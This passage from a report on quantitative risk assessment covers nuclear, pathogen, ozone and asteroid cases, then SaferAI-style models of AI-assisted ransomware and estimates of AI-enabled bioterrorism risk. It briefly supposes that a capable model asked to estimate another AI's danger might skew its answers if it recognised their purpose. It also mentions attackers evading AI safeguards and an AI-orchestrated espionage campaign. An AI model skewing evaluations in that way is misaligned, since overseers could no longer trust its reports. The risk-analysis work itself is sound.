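Some of the table's comparisons are unfairly harsh. WASH-1400 covered only American water-cooled reactors, and of those in commercial service, only Three Mile Island has had a core melt. These reactors have run for more than 4,500 reactor-years. At the estimated rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 4,500 reactor-years would be about 20%, so the American record does not refute the estimate. *WASH-1400* (1981), an industry-funded analysis published after Three Mile Island, even argued from operating experience, including the US Navy's, that the original study could not have underestimated the probability. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the same industry institute, conceded that the study might have been too optimistic, by a factor of less than four.

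The near-miss figure agrees less well with WASH-1400's estimate. A near miss, or precursor, is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also failed. Analysts estimate how likely each one was to lead to core damage and add up the probabilities, which gives them far more data than meltdowns alone. The NRC's figure for 1969 to 1979 is 46 times the WASH-1400 estimate, well outside the study's stated margin of a factor of five.

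Raju mainly disputes the accident rates claimed by the makers of newer reactors. He calculates that if the true rate were one in ten million, as Indian officials claimed for a Russian design, the world would almost certainly not have had so many accidents. No EPR or AP1000 had entered service by 2012, so the accident record can't be used to test those two designs directly. Raju answers that the gap between the claimed rates and the record remains even if safety improved exponentially over time. This makes the makers' numbers hard to believe, although it doesn't establish the right ones. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, show that for 400 reactors, past events imply a major accident every 25 years, while the models imply one every 2,500 years.

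Wheatley and colleagues used near misses to estimate the core-damage rate in the US over time. Their estimate fell by about a factor of 100 after Three Mile Island, which they attribute to retrofits and lessons learned from the accident. Their more recent estimates roughly agree with the industry's for existing plants, at or below one in 10,000. However, analysts score near misses with the same kind of model they are trying to check, and about 30% of significant American near misses between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences the NRC's models lacked.

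Many of the missing sequences matter because they begin outside the plant. Lewis and colleagues had doubted WASH-1400's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (Ayoub and Sornette, 2022) attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. A single event can also change an estimate drastically. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) found that Fukushima increased tenfold the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year.

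### Pathogen research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported making versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government funded both projects. Critics feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic.

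*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, published by Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby in 2014, estimated the risk that a laboratory accident would start a pandemic. American records of high-containment laboratories showed four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would set off widespread transmission. Multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year. After factoring in the deaths such a pandemic might cause, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million lives per laboratory-year.

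Fouchier replied in 2015 that a pandemic from his laboratory would occur less than once in 33 billion years. He argued that records from other laboratories did not apply to his. The infections in the American data came from bacteria and a fungus, not viruses. His staff were vaccinated, wore respirators, worked with sealed equipment, and could be given antiviral drugs and quarantined if something went wrong. He lowered his estimate of the probability for each of these precautions in turn.

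Lynn Klotz and Edward Sylvester calculated in 2012 that there was an 80% chance of at least one escape from 42 institutions within 13 years. Their figure is much higher than Lipsitch and Inglesby's mostly because it covers all 42 institutions together and counts any escape, whether or not it causes a pandemic. For a single laboratory, they put the chance of an escape at about 0.3% a year. Multiplying that by the same 5% to 60% chance of wide spread gives a yearly pandemic risk of 0.015% to 0.18% per laboratory, close to Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

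Fouchier's estimate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure. He had good reasons to adjust a general infection rate for his own laboratory, and a factor of ten or even 100 might be defensible. But a factor in the millions requires the precautions to fail more or less independently, as Fukushima's generators were supposed to. A worker who doesn't notice a torn glove won't ask for antivirals or go into quarantine. The chance that the calculation is wrong is also surely much higher than the one in 33 billion it produced.

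Both the dispute and safety lapses at government facilities contributed to the funding pause. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Forgotten vials of smallpox also turned up in a government storeroom near Washington. In October the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS that could make the viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals, and asked for an assessment of the risks and benefits.

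The National Institutes of Health paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, about $1 million for the assessment. The final report, *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016), was about 1,000 pages long. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict reliably how often accidents would infect workers. It therefore focused on relative risk, comparing an accident involving a modified strain with the same accident involving a natural one. Many uncertain quantities are the same in both cases and cancel out. Gryphon could therefore identify which modifications added most to the danger, such as making a coronavirus more transmissible.

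A federal advisory board used the assessment when it recommended extra review for only a small subset of experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted such a review in December 2017, and the funding pause ended the same day. Reviewers had to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks, but the policy set no numerical limit on risk. Gryphon's assessment seems to have helped narrow the policy's scope, while the accidents did more to put the subject on the agenda.

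The settlement did not last. The department's reviewers examined only a handful of projects in the first few years, and the covid-19 pandemic revived the argument over whether the definition was too narrow. In May 2025 a presidential order again paused funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. None of this has shown whether Fouchier or his critics had the better estimate. Gryphon did suggest a practical step, collecting data on laboratory accidents.

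### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The US banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without having observed any ozone loss. The National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 16% in 1979, then fell to between 2% and 4% in 1984, as chemists revised the reactions in their models.

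In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. The damage was getting worse as the official estimate of ozone loss reached its lowest point. The models had predicted none of the Antarctic loss because they left out reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds.

The EPA was already working on a new assessment, partly because an environmental group had sued it for failing to regulate CFCs further. In *Assessing the Risks of Trace Gases That Can Modify the Stratosphere* (1987), the agency projected CFC emissions, calculated the resulting ozone loss and additional ultraviolet light, and used studies of skin cancer to estimate the harm. In its baseline, which assumed no new controls and projected almost 90 years ahead, the agency expected more than 150 million extra skin cancers, and more than three million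 deaths from them, among Americans then alive or born by 2075.

Drafts circulated while governments were negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987. It required them to halve CFC production and use by the end of the century. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives the numbers some credit in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991). He recalls that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to overcome opposition to a strong treaty from several Reagan administration officials, because it found that the value of the lives saved far exceeded the cost of controls. The EPA later estimated that the treaty would cost the US about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3.5 trillion.

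Benedick also says that negotiators deliberately left the ozone hole out of the discussions because nobody yet knew what had caused it. Karen Litfin, a political scientist, argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole influenced the negotiators anyway, by making a precautionary treaty seem reasonable. Both accounts could be true. Opposition from the chemical industry had also weakened. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes.

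Estimates had supported cutting CFCs by half, but it was observed ozone loss that led governments to ban them. Two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, measurements from aircraft tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, and within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out by 2000 and later brought the date forward to 1996.

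The treaty made it impossible to observe the EPA's baseline, but later models suggest that the agency was right about the scale. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. In 2020 the EPA calculated that the treaty and its amendments would prevent about 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The 2020 estimate covers a different population from the 1987 projection of three million deaths, so the two match only roughly.

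### Asteroids

No large asteroid has hit a city in recorded history, but astronomers can still measure how often asteroid impacts happen. They count craters on the Moon and date them with rock samples, which gives the rate over billions of years. They also count asteroids through telescopes and calculate how often objects on such orbits should hit the Earth. The two methods use different data, so astronomers can check one against the other.

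Congress asked for a study of asteroid impacts in 1990, after an asteroid several hundred metres wide had passed within 700,000 kilometres of the Earth and astronomers had noticed it only afterwards. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992) found that most of the risk came from asteroids more than about a kilometre wide, which strike roughly once in several hundred thousand years and could ruin harvests around the world. Suppose such an impact happens once in 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity. Each person then has a one-in-two-million chance of dying from it in any year. In a population of 5.5 billion, that is more than 2,500 expected deaths a year, although the actual number is zero in almost every year.

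The 1992 study proposed six telescopes to find at least 90% of the large asteroids within 25 years. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and Congress didn't pay for them. In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as the Earth, while astronomers around the world watched. That summer, the House science committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids within ten years. NASA adopted that goal in 1998, with the size limit and 90% target from the 1992 study, though the comet seems to have made the search urgent.

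A second NASA study, in 2003, examined whether it was worth looking for smaller objects. It calculated expected casualties by size of asteroid, including deaths from tsunamis, and compared the reduction in risk with the price of different telescopes. It recommended finding 90% of potentially hazardous objects wider than 140 metres, at a cost of $236 million to $397 million. Congress wrote almost the same target into law in 2005, with a deadline of 2020. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of a number from an assessment becoming law, and no disaster happened in between.

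Congress did not provide enough money to meet the deadline, and by 2020 astronomers had found only about 40% of the 140-metre objects. They had reached the goal for large asteroids around 2011. The search also tested the 1992 study's estimate of about 2,000 kilometre-wide asteroids, give or take a factor of two. The current estimate is a little under 1,000. The risk fell even though nobody deflected an asteroid, because astronomers could calculate the orbits of the asteroids they found and rule out an impact for at least the next century.

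The estimates were weaker for small objects. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide, far too small for either search, exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Brown and colleagues (2013) concluded that objects of this size might hit the Earth several times as often as telescope surveys had suggested.

### What made the estimates useful

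The breakdown of a risk estimate was usually more useful than the total. WASH-1400's overall probability was unreliable, but its ranking of accident paths highlighted the kind of failure that later occurred at Three Mile Island. Gryphon could identify which experiments would make a laboratory accident worse, even though it could not estimate how often laboratories would start pandemics. NASA's breakdown of asteroid risk by size showed Congress the size below which it could stop searching. An assessment that publishes only a total omits most of this information.

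It also helped when someone had estimated the cost of a remedy. NASA's studies estimated the cost of telescopes, and the Council of Economic Advisers compared the lives saved with the cost of replacing CFCs. WASH-740 described a catastrophe but gave no usable probability and no way to reduce the risk, and both sides of the debate used it to support what they already believed.

Estimates were most reliable when they rested on repeated observations, as with lunar craters, and least reliable when analysts multiplied many small probabilities and assumed that they had thought of everything. The AEC, which sponsored the study, wanted reassurance, and the executive summary that provided it discredited the whole study for a time. Outside review came three years after publication but should have come before it.

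Errors did less harm where the policy was easy to revise. Models failed to predict the ozone hole, but the Montreal Protocol required governments to review its controls regularly against new science, so they could tighten the controls within three years.

These four cases were chosen because someone produced a prominent estimate in each, so they can't show how often estimates lead to good rules. They leave out harms that nobody quantified in time, and harms like those of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies called for more research to put off regulation. The rules also differed greatly in what they required. Looking for asteroids threatened nobody's business, while the limits on CFCs forced an industry to replace its products.

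## How is a risk estimate for AI-assisted cyberattacks built?

Cyberattacks are a good place to start quantifying the risks of AI because they happen every day, most of the damage is financial, and criminals already use AI to carry them out. The most detailed attempt so far comes from SaferAI. Murray and colleagues set out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of attack. Like Rasmussen's reactor study, the method divides an event into steps and estimates the probability of each one, but attackers, unlike reactor parts, look for ways around the safety systems.

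The method has six steps. Analysts choose scenarios, split each one into factors they can estimate, and estimate those factors for attackers without useful AI. They then choose indicators of what AI can do, ask experts how the factors would change as the indicators rise, and combine the answers into a range of yearly losses. Murray and colleagues designed the method to cover biological weapons and loss of control too, but they have tested it mostly on cyberattacks.

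### Choosing the scenarios

The SaferAI team describes each scenario by its attacker, its target and its method of attack. It places attackers on a five-level scale, from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Combining every attacker with every target and method would produce far too many scenarios, so the team kept those that were realistic, historically common, different from one another and likely to get some help from AI.

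Nine scenarios remained:

- invoice fraud by amateurs
- data theft using bought passwords
- theft of logins for resale
- attacks that overload a company's online services
- ransomware against small companies, and against large ones
- sabotage of small electricity networks, and of large ones
- state espionage against a weapons maker

When choosing the nine scenarios, the team left out attacks where it expected AI to make little difference. Even if AI increased the risk in all nine, it might not do so for most kinds of cyberattack.

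### The baseline for one ransomware scenario

All nine models estimate risk by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability of success and the loss per success. The team published its full working for its model of ransomware attacks on small companies, in which gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The no-AI baseline relies mostly on data from a two- to three-year period before many criminals had adopted AI.

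No public register lists such gangs, so the team estimated their number by narrowing down a larger group. It started with about 700 "affiliates", the gangs and individuals who use ransomware supplied by larger criminal groups. It assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of the gangs attacking such companies both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of the gangs doing both got in by exploiting software flaws. This left about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

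The team estimated the number of attempts a gang makes each year in three ways. It got 150 from the gang's available working hours, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number needed to collect one ransom a month. It settled on 200. Because the team showed its working, readers can see that the second and third calculations assume about 10% of attempts succeed, whereas the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At 6.4%, those two calculations would give about 550 and 625, both higher than the team's upper estimate of 500.

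The probability of success is a product of steps:

*P*(success) = *P*(*s*₁) × *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × *P*(*s*₃ | *s*₂) × … × *P*(*s*ₙ | *s*ₙ₋₁)

Here *s*₁ means that the first step succeeds, and *P*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) is the probability that the second step succeeds if the first did. For example, the 70% chance of gaining administrator rights in the table below applies only to attackers who are already running their own code on the victim's network. An attack fails if any step fails.

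| Step | Most likely chance of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Mapping the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping remote control | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
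| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the middle column gives 6.4%. No single step is very hard, but there are nine of them.

A successful attack costs the victim an estimated $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this and the ransom for $165,000, because about 30% of victims pay and the team assumed an average payment of $550,000. The average payment is hard to pin down, as security companies have published figures from about $550,000 to $3.9 million for companies of all sizes. After rounding, the baseline is:

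10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The estimate comes to 128 successful attacks a year. The team checked whether this was believable by calculating what the criminals would earn. Each gang member would make perhaps $150,000 a year after costs, which seems plausible. If all affiliates earned ransoms at the same rate, they would collect about $600 million a year. The analytics firm Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The two totals are close enough to be reassuring, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated loss.

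### From benchmark scores to attack rates

The next step is to estimate how AI changes these numbers. The team used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, as its key risk indicators because an uplift study could measure only some of the numbers directly. Nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for an experiment or test an AI that doesn't exist yet.

The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to grade the answers. Cybench has 40 practice hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team assigned one of the two benchmarks to each factor in the risk model.

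Some pairings are weak. In the model, ransom size depends on the AI's Cybench score, because some of Cybench's puzzles involve cryptography and better encryption might make victims more willing to pay. The team admits that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Several of its experts also doubted that an AI's skill at hacking puzzles predicts its skill at negotiating.

The team used another rough rule to convert a score into a level of ability. In the best BountyBench result they could find, an AI had found five of the flaws. The team had ranked the tasks from easiest to hardest, and these five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the AI as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those 14, along with three much harder ones.

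Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached then answered questions of this form: if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to this one, how likely would they be to get into the network? For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then answered again. The ransomware model has ten factors that AI might change, and the team used five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for this one scenario.

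The experts' answers varied because they disagreed about what keeps new gangs out of ransomware, a question that a benchmark score can't settle. In the workshop discussion, some thought AI would bring in new gangs by supplying skills they lacked. Others replied that skill was not the main obstacle, because a newcomer also needs criminal contacts and a reputation that makes victims take the threat seriously.

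### AI-simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the other eight, the team told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team tested the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario that the human experts had already estimated. The two groups' probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were as much as 70% lower. These errors multiply together, so an estimator who is 70% too low on attackers, attempts and damage will produce a total 37 times too low. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

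It isn't clear which group was closer to the truth, because no data connect benchmark scores to real attack rates. Both groups made odd mistakes. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks. The simulated experts sometimes expected a more capable AI to help attackers less. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because all five were the same model with different instructions. The team thinks its totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low as a result.

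Jackson and colleagues, whose review of open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts, make the more basic objection that using one AI to estimate the danger of another is circular. Both may share the same blind spots, and a more capable model might skew its answers if it recognised what they were for. Lawmakers may also trust a human panel more, even if its forecasts are no better. But few experts understand both AI and cybercrime, and a full set of risk models needs thousands of estimates. Simulated experts seem reasonable for a first draft, provided humans re-estimate the factors that matter most.

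### Combining the estimates

The team turns each expert's answers into a curve that shows how likely each value is. For probabilities it uses the beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and can lean heavily to one side. For quantities it uses a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, with the mean fixed at:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

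The most likely number of gangs is 10. If we treat 1 and 40 as absolute limits for simplicity, the mean is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, which is higher because the number could be far above 10 but not far below it. Most of the quantities in the model are skewed the same way, so multiplying the most likely values, as in the $102 million calculation, tends to understate the average loss.

The Monte Carlo stage makes 100,000 draws, each of which takes every value from the curves of one randomly chosen expert. For the small-company scenario with the AI available in October 2025, the simulated experts' answers gave a yearly loss between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, most likely $103 million. With an AI that could solve both benchmarks, the loss was between $30 million and $2.9 billion, most likely $196 million.

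The $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million baseline is a simple product, so comparing them doesn't show how much risk AI added. The team compares means instead, and on that measure AI had already increased the risk in this scenario. The range is more informative than either figure. Its upper end is about 200 times its lower end, and that spread reflects only the uncertainty that the estimators expressed.

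### What the nine models found

The estimated risk with October 2025 AI was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for invoice fraud rose the most, because AI was already good at writing personalised emails and researching victims. The estimates were significantly higher still with an AI that could solve both benchmarks.

The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts argued that AI of that period would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which may be partly true. But the team also found that part of the fall came from the estimation method. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts often gave narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean even when the central estimate barely moved. The same effect may have hidden some of the increase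 in other scenarios.

The team also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in risk, comparing the factors' logarithms because the factors multiply. In the invented hospital example, the success rate would account for 37% of the increase, and attempts and harm for about 32% each. No factor consistently contributed the most across the nine models, and attempts per attacker never did. The simulated experts thought gangs would limit their attacks to avoid attracting the police.

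*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It describes its models as more useful for comparisons, such as judging which risks deserve attention first. Even comparisons need care, because a difference between two scenarios may come from how the simulated experts set their ranges.

### Changes since October 2025

The estimates for "current" AI were probably too low from the start, because BountyBench's public results did not include the newest models. Cybench scores had already risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 tasks its developer tested it on. AI has improved a lot since then, so the estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks may now be more relevant. If so, both benchmarks need replacing, because they can't distinguish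 between models that solve every task.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described what it called the first reported cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The operation ran at machine speed but relied largely on standard, openly available tools. This fits the assumption in SaferAI's models that AI helps attackers carry out familiar attacks. It fits less well with the simulated experts' view that AI of that period would slow state spies down. One campaign can't confirm or refute the estimated losses, which also depend on how many attacks succeed and how much each one costs.

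### Correlated steps

Each probability in the SaferAI formula assumes that the attacker has passed the previous step. The formula therefore avoids the simplest version of a mistake for which models of this kind are often criticized, which is to multiply steps as if they were independent, as the calculation about Fukushima's generators did. But errors in the estimates can still be correlated. If an AI is better than expected at writing malicious code, it will probably also be better than expected at hiding it.

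Suppose an attack has two steps, and experts think attackers with a new AI are equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% success rate at each. If the steps depend on unrelated skills, the average chance of passing both is 25%. If they depend on the same skill, the average is 34%, and the probability of the worst case, where attackers pass both steps 64% of the time, doubles from a quarter to a half. An estimate that ignores this connection is therefore too low and understates the uncertainty.

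The team partly accounts for correlations between factors by using a single expert's answers throughout each simulated draw, so that an expert who is pessimistic about one step can be pessimistic about all of them. Within one expert's answers, though, it draws every value independently. Jackson and colleagues point out that the work needed for a full solution grows quickly, since a model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related. Experts who struggle to estimate one probability may do worse at estimating how two vary together, and including a badly estimated correlation could be worse than leaving it out.

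The main factors also affect one another. If attacks succeed more often, ransomware becomes more profitable and more criminals will take it up, but the model estimates the number of gangs separately from their success rate.

Assessors could instead skip the steps and ask experts directly how much they expect attackers to steal or destroy in a year. The experts could then allow for connections between the steps. But each expert might imagine a different scenario, and nobody could see which assumption had produced the answer. Narrow questions about each step are easier to answer and make disagreements visible, but they can also create false confidence, because experts may agree about every step of a model that leaves out something important. Asking both kinds of question would help check the model, since a large gap between the two answers would suggest that it had missed something.

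### Defenders who never react

In the SaferAI models, attackers improve with AI but defences stay the same. The team justifies this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be right for a small company with no security staff, but defenders don't need to match every improvement. If they cut the attackers' chance of success by a fifth at three of the nine steps, they would halve the expected loss.

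Analysts could build the defenders' reactions into the model, but this would require many more uncertain estimates. Alternatively, they could keep the model simple and update it often. Frequent updates seem more practical while the data are this poor, although the workshop participants doubted the field has enough people and money to keep up.

The models also assume that no safeguards limit attackers' use of an AI's abilities. The team argued that, at the time of the study, determined attackers could get round most safeguards. But because the estimates leave out both safeguards and defenders' responses, they are not a baseline for the risk without a new rule. A lawmaker who used them as one would probably overestimate what a new rule could achieve in these scenarios.

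### Missing scenarios

The nine scenarios are narrow and cover only a small part of cybercrime. The ten gangs in the worked example would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, less than 3% of the worldwide payments that Chainalysis recorded for 2024. The team kept narrowing its scenarios because specific questions are easier to answer, but each restriction left out more cybercrime.

Participants in the workshop suggested treating such totals as lower bounds. A lower bound is enough to justify action if it is unacceptably high, but it can't show that an AI is safe to release, because the danger may lie in a scenario that nobody modelled. The totals are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and the assumption of static defences may have made them too high.

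The risk from entirely new kinds of attack is even harder to estimate. Amateurs do not currently sabotage uranium plants, so the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any number still gives zero. The analyst would have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would try.

### Two other designs

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the decision a regulator or company has to make. They ask how likely a threat is to have crossed a set level of risk, which might trigger an audit or a pause in releasing a model. Their case study is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money.

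Jackson and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. SaferAI uses one too, but mainly to lay out its multiplication. Jackson and colleagues include defences in the network, so new evidence about defences can change the result. In an invented example, there is a 40% chance that yearly phishing losses exceed $1 billion if most companies have weak email filters and a 10% chance if most have strong ones. If the two situations are equally likely, the overall chance is 25%. If a survey then raises the probability that most companies have strong filters to 80%, the overall chance falls to 16%.

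This design addresses two of the objections to SaferAI's models, because it can represent defences and connections between causes. But it needs many more estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes can require 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A standard network can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. The result also depends on the threshold, which is a political choice.

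Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, give up precise probabilities and use broad bands, each covering roughly a factor of ten or more. Assessors work through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each might lead to harm, and also work backwards from possible harms to the features that would make them possible. They estimate likelihood with a short formula:

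*P*(harmful scenario) = *P*(capability exists) × *P*(misuse, if it exists) × *P*(harm, if misused)

They then combine the likelihood band with a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to give one of ten risk levels. Searching systematically for hazards should leave fewer scenarios out, although Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence. When plausible losses run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, an estimate of $103 million is no more reliable than "tens or hundreds of millions". But bands can hide changes that matter to a legislator. In the hospital example, AI raised expected losses from $10 million to $36 million a year, and both figures would fall within a band from $10 million to $100 million. The same band would hide the new rule's effect, because it also includes the $48 million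 expected without the rule and the $40 million lost with it.

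## How much might AI add to the risk of a deliberate epidemic?

No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic with an engineered virus, so an estimate of the risk can't start from past losses the way SaferAI's ransomware estimate did. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance of such an epidemic at about 0.15% a year, rising to about 1% a year if AI passes two specified tests.

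The report covers only "lone wolves", individuals or groups of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It defines an epidemic as a contagious outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. Because the estimate excludes state programmes, larger groups and non-contagious agents such as anthrax, it is probably a lower bound on what AI might add to total biological risk.

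### The six factors

The model is a multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people with the means × chance of laboratory success × chance of practical success × chance of trying in a given year × chance that an epidemic follows × deaths per epidemic

The first four factors vary with expertise, so Righetti estimates them separately for three groups. The arrows show what he changes once AI has passed both tests.

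| | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups, he estimates that a completed attack has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

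The evidence is best for the number of people, estimated by scaling up American statistics on degrees and wealth to the world, and for the death toll, estimated from the history of natural epidemics. The evidence for the other factors is much weaker. In interviews, some experts thought that even a biology PhD would struggle with an unfamiliar virus, while others thought most novices could learn from online resources. For practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police, the estimate relies on comparisons with other difficult crimes. An analyst could defend almost any success rate by choosing among such comparisons, since 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded but only two of 32 plots against American presidents injured their target.

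Intent is even harder to estimate. Righetti found about two people in 30 years who might have pursued a contagious weapon if they had been able to, but public records miss plots that police foiled quietly or that the plotters abandoned. His estimate of how many PhDs have such intent spans a factor of 100, from 0.03 to 3 per million. His estimate of a 20% chance that an epidemic follows relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds the details because they could help an attacker. Withholding them seems right, but it means outsiders can't check one of the six factors.

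The first test is a randomised trial. AI passes if it adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza within three months. In the second, graduates use AI to write an attack plan, and AI passes if national-security judges give the plans an average score of at least 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. Passing the second test changes nothing in the table, because Righetti assumes that better planning roughly makes up for the newcomers AI brings in being less able than the few people who can already do the laboratory work.

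### Checking the totals

One row of the published tables labels 67% and 26% as the shares of people who would still be "caught or stopped", but they are actually the shares who would succeed. A more detailed table gives almost the same figures as success rates, and the label would imply that novices get past practical obstacles more easily than experts, contradicting the text. Treating the figures as success rates also gives a total closer to the published 89,000 people capable of an attack at baseline. It gives about 124,000, while treating them as failure rates gives about 306,000.

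Righetti is also inconsistent about the success rate for graduates, which is 26% in most of the tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. If the rate were 50% for both groups of non-experts, the risk with AI would be about 2% a year instead of 1%.

A simple calculation comes close to the published yearly risks. At baseline, the PhDs contribute 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or a 0.6% chance of an attack each year. Graduates add 0.16% and everyone else 0.05%, for a total of about 0.8%. If one attack in five causes an epidemic, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.16%, compared with the published 0.15%. The same calculation with AI gives 1.1%, compared with the published 1.05%.

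Multiplying 0.16% by 2.5 million gives about 4,000 deaths a year, twice the published 2,000. With AI, the product is 28,000, twice the published 14,000. The results differ because the published figures are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation with 100,000 draws, while the 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull upwards. Righetti's range for the toll is 100,000 to 10 million, and on the lopsided (lognormal) curve he uses, the median is only about 1 million. Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 1,500, much closer to the published 2,000.

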